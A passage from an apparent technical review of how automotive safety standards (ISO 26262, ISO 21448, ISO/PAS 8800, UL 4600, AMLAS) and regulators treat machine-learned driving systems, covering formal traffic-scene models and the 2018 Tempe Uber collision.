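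The three researchers went through the 75 software techniques in Part 6 to see how much of the standard would still apply to a learned component. They sorted the 34 techniques that concern individual units into those that work unchanged, those that would need adapting, and those that do not apply. Testing values at the edge of the permitted range works unchanged because it treats the component as a black box. A walk-through, in which colleagues read the code together, would need adapting. A rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no meaning for a neural network. About 40% of the 34 techniques did not apply.

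The figure is an average over all four ASILs, and the result for ASIL D alone was worse. Most of the highly recommended techniques that still worked were ones that the standard highly recommends at the lower ASILs. However, many of the inapplicable techniques serve purposes that other methods could also serve. The rule about variable names, for example, exists to make code easier to understand. Salay and colleagues suggested that the standard should state such purposes and let developers find suitable methods. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of verification methods for machine learning, similarly identifies code inspections and measures of how much code the tests exercise as Part 6 requirements that need special treatment for neural networks.

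The 40% figure also covers only designs with learned units inside a programmed architecture. Salay and colleagues excluded end-to-end systems because they had already advised that the standard should not encourage them. They objected that such a system has no stable units. An engineer might find a part of the network that seems to detect lanes, but retraining on slightly different data could rearrange that part and invalidate any earlier assessment of it.

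Their example was NVIDIA's 2016 steering network. The objection is weaker against current systems with structured intermediate stages, but it still applies because developers train those stages together. Retraining can change the features that one stage passes to the next, even when the stages keep their names.

Researchers are still working on the missing specification. In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe (2026) proposes formally describing an operational design domain as a set of scenarios, each with a range of positions, speeds and paths for the vehicles and a description of the surroundings. Developers would then link every item in a dataset to the scenarios it illustrates, to see which scenarios have too few examples or none. These links would show whether the training data cover hard braking on a motorway, but not whether the planner learned to brake. Rabe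 has yet to evaluate the method on standard driving datasets.

### The 2018 edition and its successor

The 2018 edition widened the standard's scope more than it changed its treatment of machine learning. The first edition covered only passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg (ISO, 2011). The second covers all series-production road vehicles except mopeds, and adds parts on semiconductors and motorcycles. In Part 6, "software unit testing" became "software unit verification", a broader term that also includes reviews and analysis.

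In 2019, *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* predicted that the new edition, together with the then-emerging SOTIF specification, would provide a way to handle autonomous vehicles. Seven years later, Rabe writes, citing several studies, that ISO 26262 still does not readily accommodate systems based on machine learning, mainly because developers build them by a different process.

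ISO confirmed Part 6 in 2024 and has marked it for revision. The third edition is now reaching the public draft stage. ISO lists 14 October 2026 as the start of a twelve-week ballot on the draft of Part 5 (hardware), and gives the same date for Part 8 (supporting processes) and Part 10 (guidance). National standards bodies vote and comment during the ballot, so the text can still change after voting closes in January 2027. HORIBA MIRA's slides put publication in the last quarter of 2027.

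The content of the new edition is less certain. DIN's *ISO/WD 26262-3*, the German standards institute's entry for the new Part 3, shows that the part's title will change from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level". UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (January 2024), a blog post from a certification company, included artificial intelligence among the topics that the new edition needed to cover. The post is weak evidence of what the final text will require, because it predates most of the drafting.

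### Formal methods are optional

A common misreading of ISO 26262 is that an ASIL D system needs a mathematical proof of safety. For each stage of software development, Part 6 lists methods and grades them by ASIL. Salay and colleagues explain the marks: ++ means highly recommended, + means recommended, and o means that the standard makes no recommendation for or against. These are the marks in the 2018 edition for describing a software unit's design and verifying the unit:

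| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-formal notation | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Formal notation | + | + | + | + |
| Inspection | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Semi-formal verification | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Formal verification | o | o | + | + |

Part 6 recommends formal notation at every ASIL and formal verification only at C and D, but it highly recommends neither at any level. It does highly recommend semi-formal notations, such as state diagrams, whose symbols have fixed rules but not a complete mathematical meaning. Developers may choose a different combination of methods if they can justify it. IEC 61508, by contrast, highly recommends formal methods for systems at its higher integrity levels, according to *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*.

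ISO 26262 requires a safety case, and a proof can be part of the evidence in it. The premise that standards accept analytical inference therefore holds for ISO 26262. An assessor could accept a proof that the planner always respects the 34-metre gap as verification of the planner requirement, if the proof covers the software in the car and not only a simplified model of it.

*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) reports that Leitner-Fischer and Leue examined the recommendations in ISO 26262 and concluded that formal methods support the standard's process, in particular by making safety requirements traceable. But it found that theirs was the only work to address the whole standard, and that they had not applied it to a system.

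*Multiple Analyses, Requirements Once* (2019) reports that requirements were the most serious obstacle to using formal methods at Ford. Almost every verification tool had its own input language, and most developers knew little about formal verification. The Ford team therefore wrote requirements in a restricted form of text and generated the tools' inputs automatically. Their experience shows how to make formal verification easier to use, but they worked only on features rated QM, so it provides no example at ASIL D.

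### Compliance and good driving

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, so compliance with it is not evidence that a car makes good driving decisions. The scope of Part 6 (ISO, 2018) states that the standard does not address "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is wrong with it. BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety product development at the software level*, the British publication of the 2011 text, contains the same exclusion. It lists adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, among the systems that may have their own performance standards.

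A malfunction is a failure or unintended behaviour relative to the design intent. If a builder intends the car to follow at 10 metres at 108 km/h, a planner that does so is not malfunctioning, even though that gap is far too short. Developing that planner to ASIL D would make the car more likely to keep that unsafe gap. According to HORIBA MIRA's slides, people use the term "ASIL" too readily without context, and some developers treat the standard as a list of boxes to tick.

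Learned planners make the boundary between ISO 26262 and SOTIF harder to draw. Suppose the planner accelerates towards Car 2 because its training data contained too few braking cars, while the computer works and runs the network as trained. Salay and colleagues count defects in a training set as faults, which would bring the case under ISO 26262. Another engineer could call it a performance shortcoming, which belongs to SOTIF. A written requirement about the gap makes the classification easier, because the acceleration then clearly violates something the builder intended. The builder can write this requirement for an end-to-end system as well as for a planner with a formal scene model, because it refers to the gap on the road, whether or not the software contains a number for it.

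## What the later standards and regulators require

ISO 21448 covers failures that can occur without anything in the car being broken, such as when the planner accelerates towards Car 2 because it lacks training on braking cars. The standard defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in the specification or limits on performance (ISO, 2022). One of its examples is a cruise control that follows too closely because its specification of the following distance was incomplete, which is the same defect as in the planner that keeps 10 metres at 108 km/h.

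The boundary between the two standards is partly a convention. The introduction to ISO 21448 says engineers could treat functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but it separates the two because they need different remedies. A table of hazard sources assigns the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to ISO 21448, so a learned planner's bad decisions usually fall under that standard.

The standard describes such failures as a chain in which a triggering condition in the traffic activates an insufficiency, which leads to hazardous behaviour. In the motorway example, Car 2 braking hard is the triggering condition, the planner's poor model of braking cars is the insufficiency, and accelerating is the hazardous behaviour. The first edition, published in June 2022, applies to every level of automation from driver assistance upwards.

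### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the builder knows about them and whether they are hazardous. Car 2 braking gently 60 metres ahead is known and safe. If simulation shows that the planner reacts too late when Car 1 cuts in at 20 metres, that scenario is known and unsafe, and the builder can improve the planner or restrict the operational design domain. Unknown, unsafe scenarios are the hardest to deal with. For example, a car transporter might change lanes while the perception system detects its load as several separate cars, and nobody may have considered this scenario until a test car encounters it. Unknown, safe scenarios cause no harm, but the builder cannot cite them as evidence.

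For known scenarios, the standard sets out separate verification of sensing, planning and actuation, followed by verification of the integrated system. For unknown scenarios, the builder has to estimate the remaining risk, and long road tests are one way to look for such scenarios. The builder also sets an acceptance criterion derived from traffic statistics, such as one accident per so many kilometres. A validation target, such as an endurance run of a given number of hours without hazardous behaviour, makes the criterion testable. Monitoring continues after release.

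A formal scene model helps most with the known scenarios. Engineers can vary the lanes, distances and speeds systematically, and a proof can cover every combination the model allows. The model helps much less with the car transporter, because it would represent the transporter as several cars, and any proof would then be about the wrong scene.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that supported the approval of BMW's first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Drawing on that experience, they object that ISO 21448 suggests breaking an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle down into performance figures for its components but is vague about how.

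Their own method combines calculation with test data. In a simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors missed the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. Allowing for the limited sample, Werling and colleagues estimate the sensors' failure probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ at 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

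p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

A builder who tested the car as a black box would need about 100,000 successful stops without a failure to support the same figure. Knowing how the parts combine reduces the data needed by a factor of about 100. But this reduction depends on the parts failing independently, and thick fog could blind a camera and a laser scanner together. The method also needs a system with identifiable parts but not typed objects and relations, so it supports using a modular system more than a formal scene model.

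### ISO/PAS 8800: an argument for each project

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both earlier standards to AI in series-production road vehicles. According to its introduction, uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on the process or the product. It therefore concentrates on principles for building an assurance argument for each project. It covers all AI methods in principle but deals mainly with machine learning.

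The builder of the motorway planner would start with a safety requirement from the analysis of the whole car, such as slowing down whenever the gap is less than g. ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on refining that requirement for a trained model, specifying and checking the datasets, choosing an architecture, testing the model, and analysing the causes of its errors. The builder must combine this evidence in a safety argument and re-evaluate that argument periodically once the car is on the road. An informative annex deals with identifying software units inside neural networks, the difficulty that led Salay and colleagues to object to end-to-end systems.

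ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis for the whole vehicle. Nolte and colleagues point out that it presupposes system-level safety requirements. Werling and colleagues consider this a serious gap because, at level 3, the earlier standards do not explain how to derive the performance figures that an AI component has to meet. A builder can therefore follow ISO/PAS 8800 carefully and still be unable to justify the performance figure in the top-level claim of the safety argument.

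The standards have other gaps when a vehicle uses a language model. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) builds a safety argument for such a vehicle, with delayed steering as the hazard. It finds the existing solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete, and notes that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, the problem of making a model pursue what people intend.

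The document is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. Its first edition came out in December 2024, and ISO has marked it for revision. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two projects for a series of full standards. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will cover definitions and concepts, and *Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements that do not depend on the technology or its application. Later parts can add requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning. Both projects have only just begun, so the 2024 edition will remain the reference for some time.

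### ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600

ISO/TS 5083 is a technical specification for the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems, published in 2025 according to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025). *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes it as a safety framework for the whole system, aimed particularly at levels 3 and 4, where a human driver is no longer the immediate fallback. The specification treats AI algorithms as software components that need their own safety documents and validation. Its Annex B applies the approach of ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving, so a builder can use ISO/TS 5083 for the vehicle-level safety case and ISO/PAS 8800 for the learned planner within it.

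UL 4600, an American standard for the safety case itself, applies to autonomous products that operate without human supervision, including self-driving cars. It requires a safety case and lists topics the case must address, such as machine learning and its training data, but leaves the choice of technology to the builder. UL published the first edition in 2020 and the third in 2023. An assessor using UL 4600 would ask whether the argument for the motorway planner has left out a relevant hazard, such as Car 1 cutting in without signalling, and whether the evidence supports each claim. The standard does not set the minimum gap.

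### Explanation without a scene model

None of these documents requires a planner to use a formal scene model or to be interpretable throughout, but some of their requirements are easier to meet with a system that people can analyse. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) examines the clauses on explanation in ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS, a University of York method for building the safety case of a learned component. It finds that all four describe required outcomes without prescribing methods. ISO/PAS 8800 treats explainability as a safety-related property, but the details are in an informative annex.

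The four NVIDIA researchers turned the clauses into 19 criteria spread over seven stages of development and use. They then judged whether each of six kinds of explanation method could produce the required type of output. ISO/PAS 8800, for example, requires a safety analysis that identifies AI errors and their causes. If low sun makes the car notice Car 1 late, a useful analysis links the sunlight to the late detection and the late detection to the late braking. SHAP, a popular method that scores how much each input contributed to an output, returns only a ranked list. In one failure caused by a change in brightness, it ranked brightness eighth.

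Priyadershi and colleagues conclude that causal models are structurally necessary for identifying hazards, managing data and investigating incidents. That conclusion depends on their reading of the standards. They interpret a requirement to identify causes as calling for a method that can predict what would happen if someone changed one factor and held the others fixed. They acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less.

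Their experiment also shows that output of the right type can be far from a correct explanation. They altered 1,996 recorded drives in seven ways, including fog, rain and darkness, and measured how much an end-to-end model's planned path changed. A direct comparison found an effect for all seven alterations, but the fitted causal model linked only three to the change in path. When they tried to diagnose the cause of a failure from the system's later signals, they were right about 30% of the time, no better than always guessing the most common cause.

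Even on this strict reading, engineers fit the causal model afterwards to explain a system's behaviour. The planner does not have to use the model, and the model's variables can be weather and lighting instead of cars and lanes. The standards may therefore require end-to-end developers to explain more than they usually do, without requiring them to adopt a different kind of planner.

Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, go further and doubt that proof is a realistic goal for complex AI systems at present. They favour assurance based on data, because a learned system's behaviour depends on its data and retraining invalidates earlier proofs. This assurance includes checking during driving that the traffic still resembles the training data. Their objection is strong against proofs about a large network's whole behaviour, but weaker against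 a proof about a separate checker with fixed rules, because that proof stays valid when the builder retrains the planner.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS; Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives a fuller account of how to argue from data. It divides the work into six stages, each ending with a template for part of the safety case. It focuses on supervised learning carried out before deployment, so it fits a planner trained on recordings of human drivers better than one that learns by trial and error.

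The first stage, scoping, determines what the rest of the car needs from the learned component. For the motorway planner, one requirement might be to slow down whenever the gap to the vehicle ahead is less than g, on a dry motorway at up to 110 km/h. Hawkins and colleagues state that such a requirement should not depend on the machine-learning technology. They also allow a less demanding requirement if other components provide redundancy, as a separate emergency brake could for the planner.

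In the second stage, engineers translate the requirement into terms that suit the model. If the planner outputs six waypoints half a second apart, "slow down" could mean that each distance between waypoints is at least one metre shorter than the one before, which amounts to braking at 4 metres per second squared. The engineers must then check that the reworded requirement still controls the original hazard. If Car 1 cuts in at 20 metres and brakes hard, 4 metres per second squared may be too gentle, and the requirement would need another revision.

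In the third stage, engineers specify what the datasets must contain, then collect and check the data. They also keep some data apart for later verification. In this example, they would need cut-ins from both sides at many speeds and distances, including gaps well below 34 metres. Many human drivers follow at 25 metres on a motorway without slowing down. A planner that imitated them accurately would violate the requirement, so the engineers would have to remove or correct those examples in recordings of human driving.

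In the fourth stage, the developers choose a type of model, train it and test it, and explain their choices in the safety case. In the fifth stage, they use the verification data to check whether the trained planner meets the second-stage requirements on scenes it has not seen. AMLAS also allows formal verification here, so a proof can replace or supplement some of the tests. If Car 1's cut-ins produce too many violations, the developers go back to the data or the training, or reconsider the requirement.

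In the sixth stage, the builder integrates the model into the car and tests it there. A planner that passed the fifth stage with exact distances can fail here, because perception may place Car 1 at 26 metres when it is at 20, or the planner may receive the position a tenth of a second late.

The stages are the same for an end-to-end system, although the engineers would need a separate measurement of the gap in every recording. AMLAS assumes that the requirements from the rest of the safety case are correct, so following it would not reveal that g is too small.

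### What regulators ask for

Regulators are also moving towards safety cases. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (*First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, The Straits Times, 2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation, for countries where authorities approve vehicles before sale, and a Global Technical Regulation, which is also open to countries that let manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States.

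GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes the proposal for the second instrument, which requires manufacturers to provide a safety management system, a safety case for the entire driving task, monitoring after deployment, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), automated driving must also match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. GlobalAutoRegs records that Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

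This approach lets the builder submit a proof, test results or both, but places a heavy burden on the officials who have to judge the argument. According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary, the draft guidance for the rules has sections on safety cases and the credibility of simulations, and creates no new obligations. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the advocacy director of the FIA, the international motoring federation, called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

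Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM reported a delay of about a month, while The Straits Times reported January 2027. The later date fits the usual waiting period of about six months for UN Regulations.

The European Union has had its own approval route for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Regulation 2022/1426 combines an assessment of the manufacturer's safety documents and management system with the whole-vehicle scenario tests that Eriksson analysed. In March 2025 the European Commission announced plans to amend the framework to allow more uses and larger numbers of vehicles, starting with automated parking.

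Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government has said it will implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. The Act sets a standard for the quality of the driving but does not prescribe a software architecture.

The United States does not require federal approval of a driving system before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, while states set their own conditions for testing and operation. Companies may also publish safety self-assessments. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment* (2026), for example, covers the operational design domain, road tests, remote assistance and incident response. The new UN text could bring the American system closer to safety cases. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone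 for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, emphasises that the text relies on a structured argument instead of a single performance threshold. But the United States would have to adopt the text through its own rulemaking before it became binding there.

### The review of Aurora's safety case

A company can commission an outside assessment even when the law does not require one. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, hired the engineering firm Edge Case in the first quarter of 2026 to review its safety case. *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring*, Aurora's account of how it builds the case, describes two types of evidence. Product evidence includes technical specifications, test plans and test results. Process evidence shows that people produced those documents with enough rigour and independence. A claim about keeping a safe gap would need both, such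 as the results of braking tests and a record of who reviewed them.

The review took three months. Edge Case examined the structure of the whole safety case, then checked a sample of claims against the underlying evidence. It compared the work with safety elements from the US road-safety regulator and with industry standards, including UL 4600 and ISO 26262. It concluded that the safety case was well structured, substantively aligned with industry best practice and actively maintained.

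*Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) describes a similar division of labour. Assessors first trace the argument to safety cases that other experts have reviewed, which helps them find missing claims. They then evaluate the quality of the evidence. This review can expose an unsupported claim or a test that does not match the operational design domain. Assessors do not measure the crash rate again, and they can accept a learned planner without a proof if the evidence for the claims is good enough.

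The Aurora review is hard to assess from outside because the announcement gives neither the sample size nor any shortcomings the reviewers found. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, also sits on Edge Case's board. Both Edge Case and Trucknews' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case* disclose this and report that he had no part in selecting the project or influencing the findings. Disclosure lets readers allow for the conflict of interest but does not remove it, particularly since Aurora was also the paying client. Waymo (2025) had earlier hired TÜV SÜD, a large testing and certification company, to audit its safety case programme. Both companies hired their own auditors, whereas a regulator assessing a safety case under the new UN rules would not be working for the manufacturer.

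## Describing a traffic scene formally

The standards allow proofs, but a proof about the motorway car can only cover what its scene model contains. The argument for formal scene models therefore also requires that such a model can express what matters for safety. Describing the minimum gap takes only a few numbers, but describing how the car should make room for Car 1 when it signals also takes lanes, an indicator light and intentions.

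### Scene, situation and scenario

Much of the work on scene models uses the definitions in *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving* (Ulbrich, Menzel et al., 2015). A scene is the snapshot that the planner works from. It consists of scenery, dynamic elements, the "self-representations" of road users, and the relationships among these. Scenery is whatever stays in place, such as lanes and signs. It also includes the weather, which counts as fixed within a snapshot. Dynamic elements move or can move, so they include parked cars. A self-representation records a road user's own state and abilities, such as its field of view. Ulbrich and colleagues rejected an earlier definition that let one scene last for a whole overtaking manoeuvre, because it is hard to determine when such a manoeuvre ends.

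A situation is what one road user has to consider when choosing what to do at a given moment. The software derives it from the scene by selecting what is relevant and adding the road user's goals and values. For example, a cyclist on a separate cycle lane beside the car is always part of the scene, but belongs to the car's situation only if the car is going to turn across that lane. This selection saves computing time but, like *AIBA*'s cut-off for unimportant links, it can leave a dangerous object out of the model that a proof covers.

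A scenario is a sequence of scenes linked by actions and events, such as Car 1 signalling, changing lane and braking. Engineers can check a minimum gap in a single scene, but they need a scenario to check that the car restores the gap within a few seconds of another vehicle cutting in.

### The six-layer model

To check whether a scene model leaves something out, a builder needs a list to compare it with. Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) provide one in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*. They took a model that the German research project PEGASUS had used for motorways and extended it to city streets.

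| Layer | Contents | Example on the motorway |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Lanes, markings, permanent signs, road surface | The three lanes |
| 2. Roadside structures | Guardrails, buildings, trees, bridges | A guardrail |
| 3. Temporary modifications of layers 1 and 2 | Roadworks, fallen trees, markings covered by soil | Temporary lane markings |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, people, animals, loose objects | Cars 1, 2 and 3 |
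| 5. Environmental conditions | Weather, light, wet or icy roads | A dry road |
| 6. Digital information | Radio messages, states of traffic lights and switchable signs | The speed limit on an overhead display |

An object can change layers. A tree beside the road is in layer 2, moves to layer 4 while falling, and is in layer 3 once it lies across the carriageway.

The gap requirement takes the distance and speeds from layer 4, but its braking limits depend on layer 5. A scene model that contains only vehicles would therefore miss the increase in the required gap from 34 metres to 53 on a wet road. Scholtes and colleagues describe the six layers as an informally specified taxonomy on which others could build a formal one, so the layers serve as a checklist but not as a language for proofs.

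### The motorway scene as a list and as a graph

The simplest formal scene model is an object list, which gives each road user a row of values. Zipfl and Zöllner (2021), in *Towards Traffic Scene Description*, start from a list with ten values per road user: two coordinates for position, a heading, two components each for velocity and acceleration, a width, a length and a class. Here is a shortened version for the motorway, with invented figures:

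| Road user | Class | Metres ahead | Metres to the left | Speed (m/s) | Acceleration (m/s²) | Length (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Car | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Car 1 | Car | 24.5 | 3.5 | 30 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Car 2 | Car | 60 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Car 3 | Car | 15 | −3.5 | 10 | −3 | 4.5 |

The positions are those of the cars' centres, so the gap to Car 2 is 60 minus 4.5, or 55.5 metres, which is more than 34. If Car 1 moved across now, it would leave a gap of 20 metres, which is too short. The list is enough to answer both questions on a straight road. On a bend, a car directly ahead may be in a different lane, and the list alone does not show which lane it is in.

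A semantic scene graph adds that information. It has a node for each road user and an edge for each relation between two of them. Zipfl and Zöllner match the road users to the lanes of a highly accurate map and then create edges of three types. A longitudinal edge joins vehicles driving one behind the other, a lateral edge joins vehicles in adjacent lanes, and an intersecting edge joins vehicles whose lanes cross or merge. Each edge also carries a distance, measured along the lane or to the point where the lanes meet. The motorway scene becomes:

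- longitudinal: self-driving car to Car 2, 60 metres
- lateral: self-driving car to Car 1, 24.5 metres
- lateral: self-driving car to Car 3, 15 metres
- lateral: Car 1 to Car 2, 35.5 metres
- lateral: Car 3 to Car 2, 45 metres

The graph shows which vehicle the car is following, even on a bend, and which vehicles' paths cross the car's own at a junction. But it has no edge between Cars 1 and 3, because a lateral edge can span only one lane change. Both cars could move into the middle lane and collide, and a rule that checks only vehicles joined by an edge would miss this danger.

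Car 1's lane change also shows that exact symbols can have blurred boundaries. Zipfl and Zöllner score how well a vehicle matches a lane with

P = exp(−d²/2σ²) · exp(−(cos φ − 1)²/2ρ²)

where d is the distance from the lane's centreline, φ is the angle between vehicle and lane, and σ and ρ set how quickly the score falls. Take lanes 3.5 metres wide, a σ of 1 metre and an angle small enough to ignore. When Car 1 has drifted a metre to the right, it scores 0.61 for the left lane and 0.04 for the middle one. When it is astride the marking, it scores 0.22 for both, and the graph can hold a lateral and a longitudinal edge between the same two cars. A rule about the gap to "the vehicle ahead" must therefore specify the score at which Car 1 becomes that vehicle.

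Neither version records that Car 1 is signalling, because none of the ten values represents an indicator light. An engineer can add an eleventh value for the light, but only if they think to include it.

### Words and rules instead of numbers

Some graphs use words instead of numerical distances. *Trustworthy Automated Driving through Qualitative Scene Understanding and Explanations* (Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2024) describes one called the Qualitative Explainable Graph (QXG). It records, over successive moments, how far apart two objects are, where they are relative to each other and whether they are approaching. The paper's software built the graph in under 50 milliseconds even with 160 objects in view, so a car could build it while driving.

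Words such as "close" and "far" are too coarse to express the minimum safe gap. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) gives "very close", "close", "far" and "very far" as a possible set of distances. If "close" ran from 15 to 40 metres, it would cover both a dangerous gap of 20 metres and an acceptable one of 35. A boundary at 34 metres would help only at one combination of speeds, because the minimum gap varies with speed.

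Belmecheri and colleagues instead use QXG to explain a manoeuvre after it has happened. They trained classifiers on 595 recorded scenes and tested them on another 255. Given an action such as stopping, a classifier scores how well each pair of objects accounts for it. In one example, it picked out the approaching car from many objects at a car-park junction. The researchers call the result a rationalisation from an external perspective, so it need not match what the planner computed. *Explainable Scene Understanding with Qualitative Representations and Graph Neural Networks* (2025) feeds the same kind of graph into a neural network and reports better results than with simpler learning methods, although, as with FlowDrive, a readable input does not make the network itself readable.

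An ontology goes further than a graph by including general knowledge. As Zipfl and Zöllner explain, one part holds concepts, relations and rules, and the other holds the particular objects in the scene. For the motorway, the general part might contain the rule that a vehicle signalling towards a neighbouring lane intends to enter it, and the particular part would record that Car 1 is in lane 3 and signalling right. A reasoning program can then infer that Car 1 intends to enter lane 2, where the self-driving car is. With the relevant traffic law added, it could also work out who has priority. An ontology is therefore best suited to rules about lanes and intentions, but the gap calculation still needs the numbers from the object list.

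### Describing a test and driving a car

Many scene models are made for use outside the car, such as setting up simulations. Babikian, Semeráth and Varró (2023), in *Concretization of Abstract Traffic Scene Specifications Using Metaheuristic Search*, start with an abstract description, such as "Car 1 is to the left of the self-driving car and close to it". Because a simulator needs exact positions, their program translates the description into numerical constraints and searches a real road map for positions that satisfy them. They give an example of why the starting scene matters. A vehicle cuts in front of another, which brakes abruptly, and the self-driving car is behind them both. The self-driving car crashes if it starts close behind, but has time to slow down if it starts far back, even though the other vehicles behave identically in both cases.

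One formal language for describing traffic scenes has ten relation symbols, including "ahead", "far" and "can see", and each relation can be true, false, unknown or contradictory. If one line of a description puts Car 1 on the right and another denies it, the program reports an error before anyone runs the test. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) works in the opposite direction, using scene graphs to find scenarios in recorded drives.

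A test description defines its scene, so it cannot be wrong about it, whereas a moving car has to work out its scene from sensor readings. The six-layer model deliberately avoids this problem. It includes fog, for example, but not what the fog hides from a particular car, and it leaves out road users' goals and expected behaviour. Success at describing tests is therefore only weak evidence that a car can use the same language to drive. Some work is intended for use with the driving system. For example, *Abstract Scene Graphs* (2025) formalises spatial properties of driving functions so that engineers can monitor them.

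### The fixed vocabulary

The main objection to formal scene models is that people choose the classes and relations before the car drives in traffic, as with the three classes in *AIBA*. Babikian and colleagues designed their language to allow new symbols, and adding one is easy once somebody knows that it is missing. But people may not notice the omission until the car encounters a scene that the model cannot fully describe.

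Ulbrich and colleagues recognised this problem in 2015. They included "model-incompliant" information in the scene, meaning measurements that the software cannot classify or track, and types of object that nobody considered at design time. They warned that many systems ignored such information even though it could matter for functional safety.

Designers can also make false assumptions about a class. A model may have an adequate symbol for pedestrians and still fail because its designers assumed that pedestrians cross only at marked crossings. A 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, showed how such assumptions can combine with an incomplete vocabulary.

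### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a multi-lane road in Tempe, away from any crossing. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with an operator on board and hit her at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct how the system had classified her.

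The system could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It predicted the object's path from its past positions and from the typical goal of its class, so that a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally continue along that lane. Objects in the "other" class had no goal. The system treated them as stationary and disregarded them unless they were directly in the car's path. This is how it classified the woman:

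| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
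| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the pedestrian's past positions and treated her as a new object. It had tracked her across the road for over four seconds before it predicted that she would be in the car's lane. By then, avoiding her required braking above the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared. As designed for emergencies, the system suppressed braking for one second to guard against false alarms and give the operator time to take over. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

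The car could have stopped in time if the system had predicted that the woman would keep walking and had braked earlier. When the system first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away, based on the recorded speeds. It could have stopped in about 42 metres, even within the system's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake, so it did not need more powerful brakes or earlier detection.

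The system failed partly because it never classified her as a pedestrian, although it had a class for pedestrians. Correct classification would not have fully solved the problem, because the system assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could extend the path of someone it had continuously recognised as a pedestrian, but it did not account for the possibility that this person would cross the road. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed this foreseeable risk, and also criticised the company's safety culture.

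The collision does not show that systems with named classes are bound to fail in this way. Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving, also recognises pedestrians and bicyclists. In Volvo's simulations, it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, although the simulations assumed ideal sensors. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's past positions when its class changed and to allow for people crossing anywhere. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber reran the sensor data with a version from September 2018 and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber ran this test itself, and the new version also contained other changes. The result suggests that engineers could repair the vocabulary, but they did so only after the fatal collision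 had revealed the problem.

### Allowing for what the model cannot name

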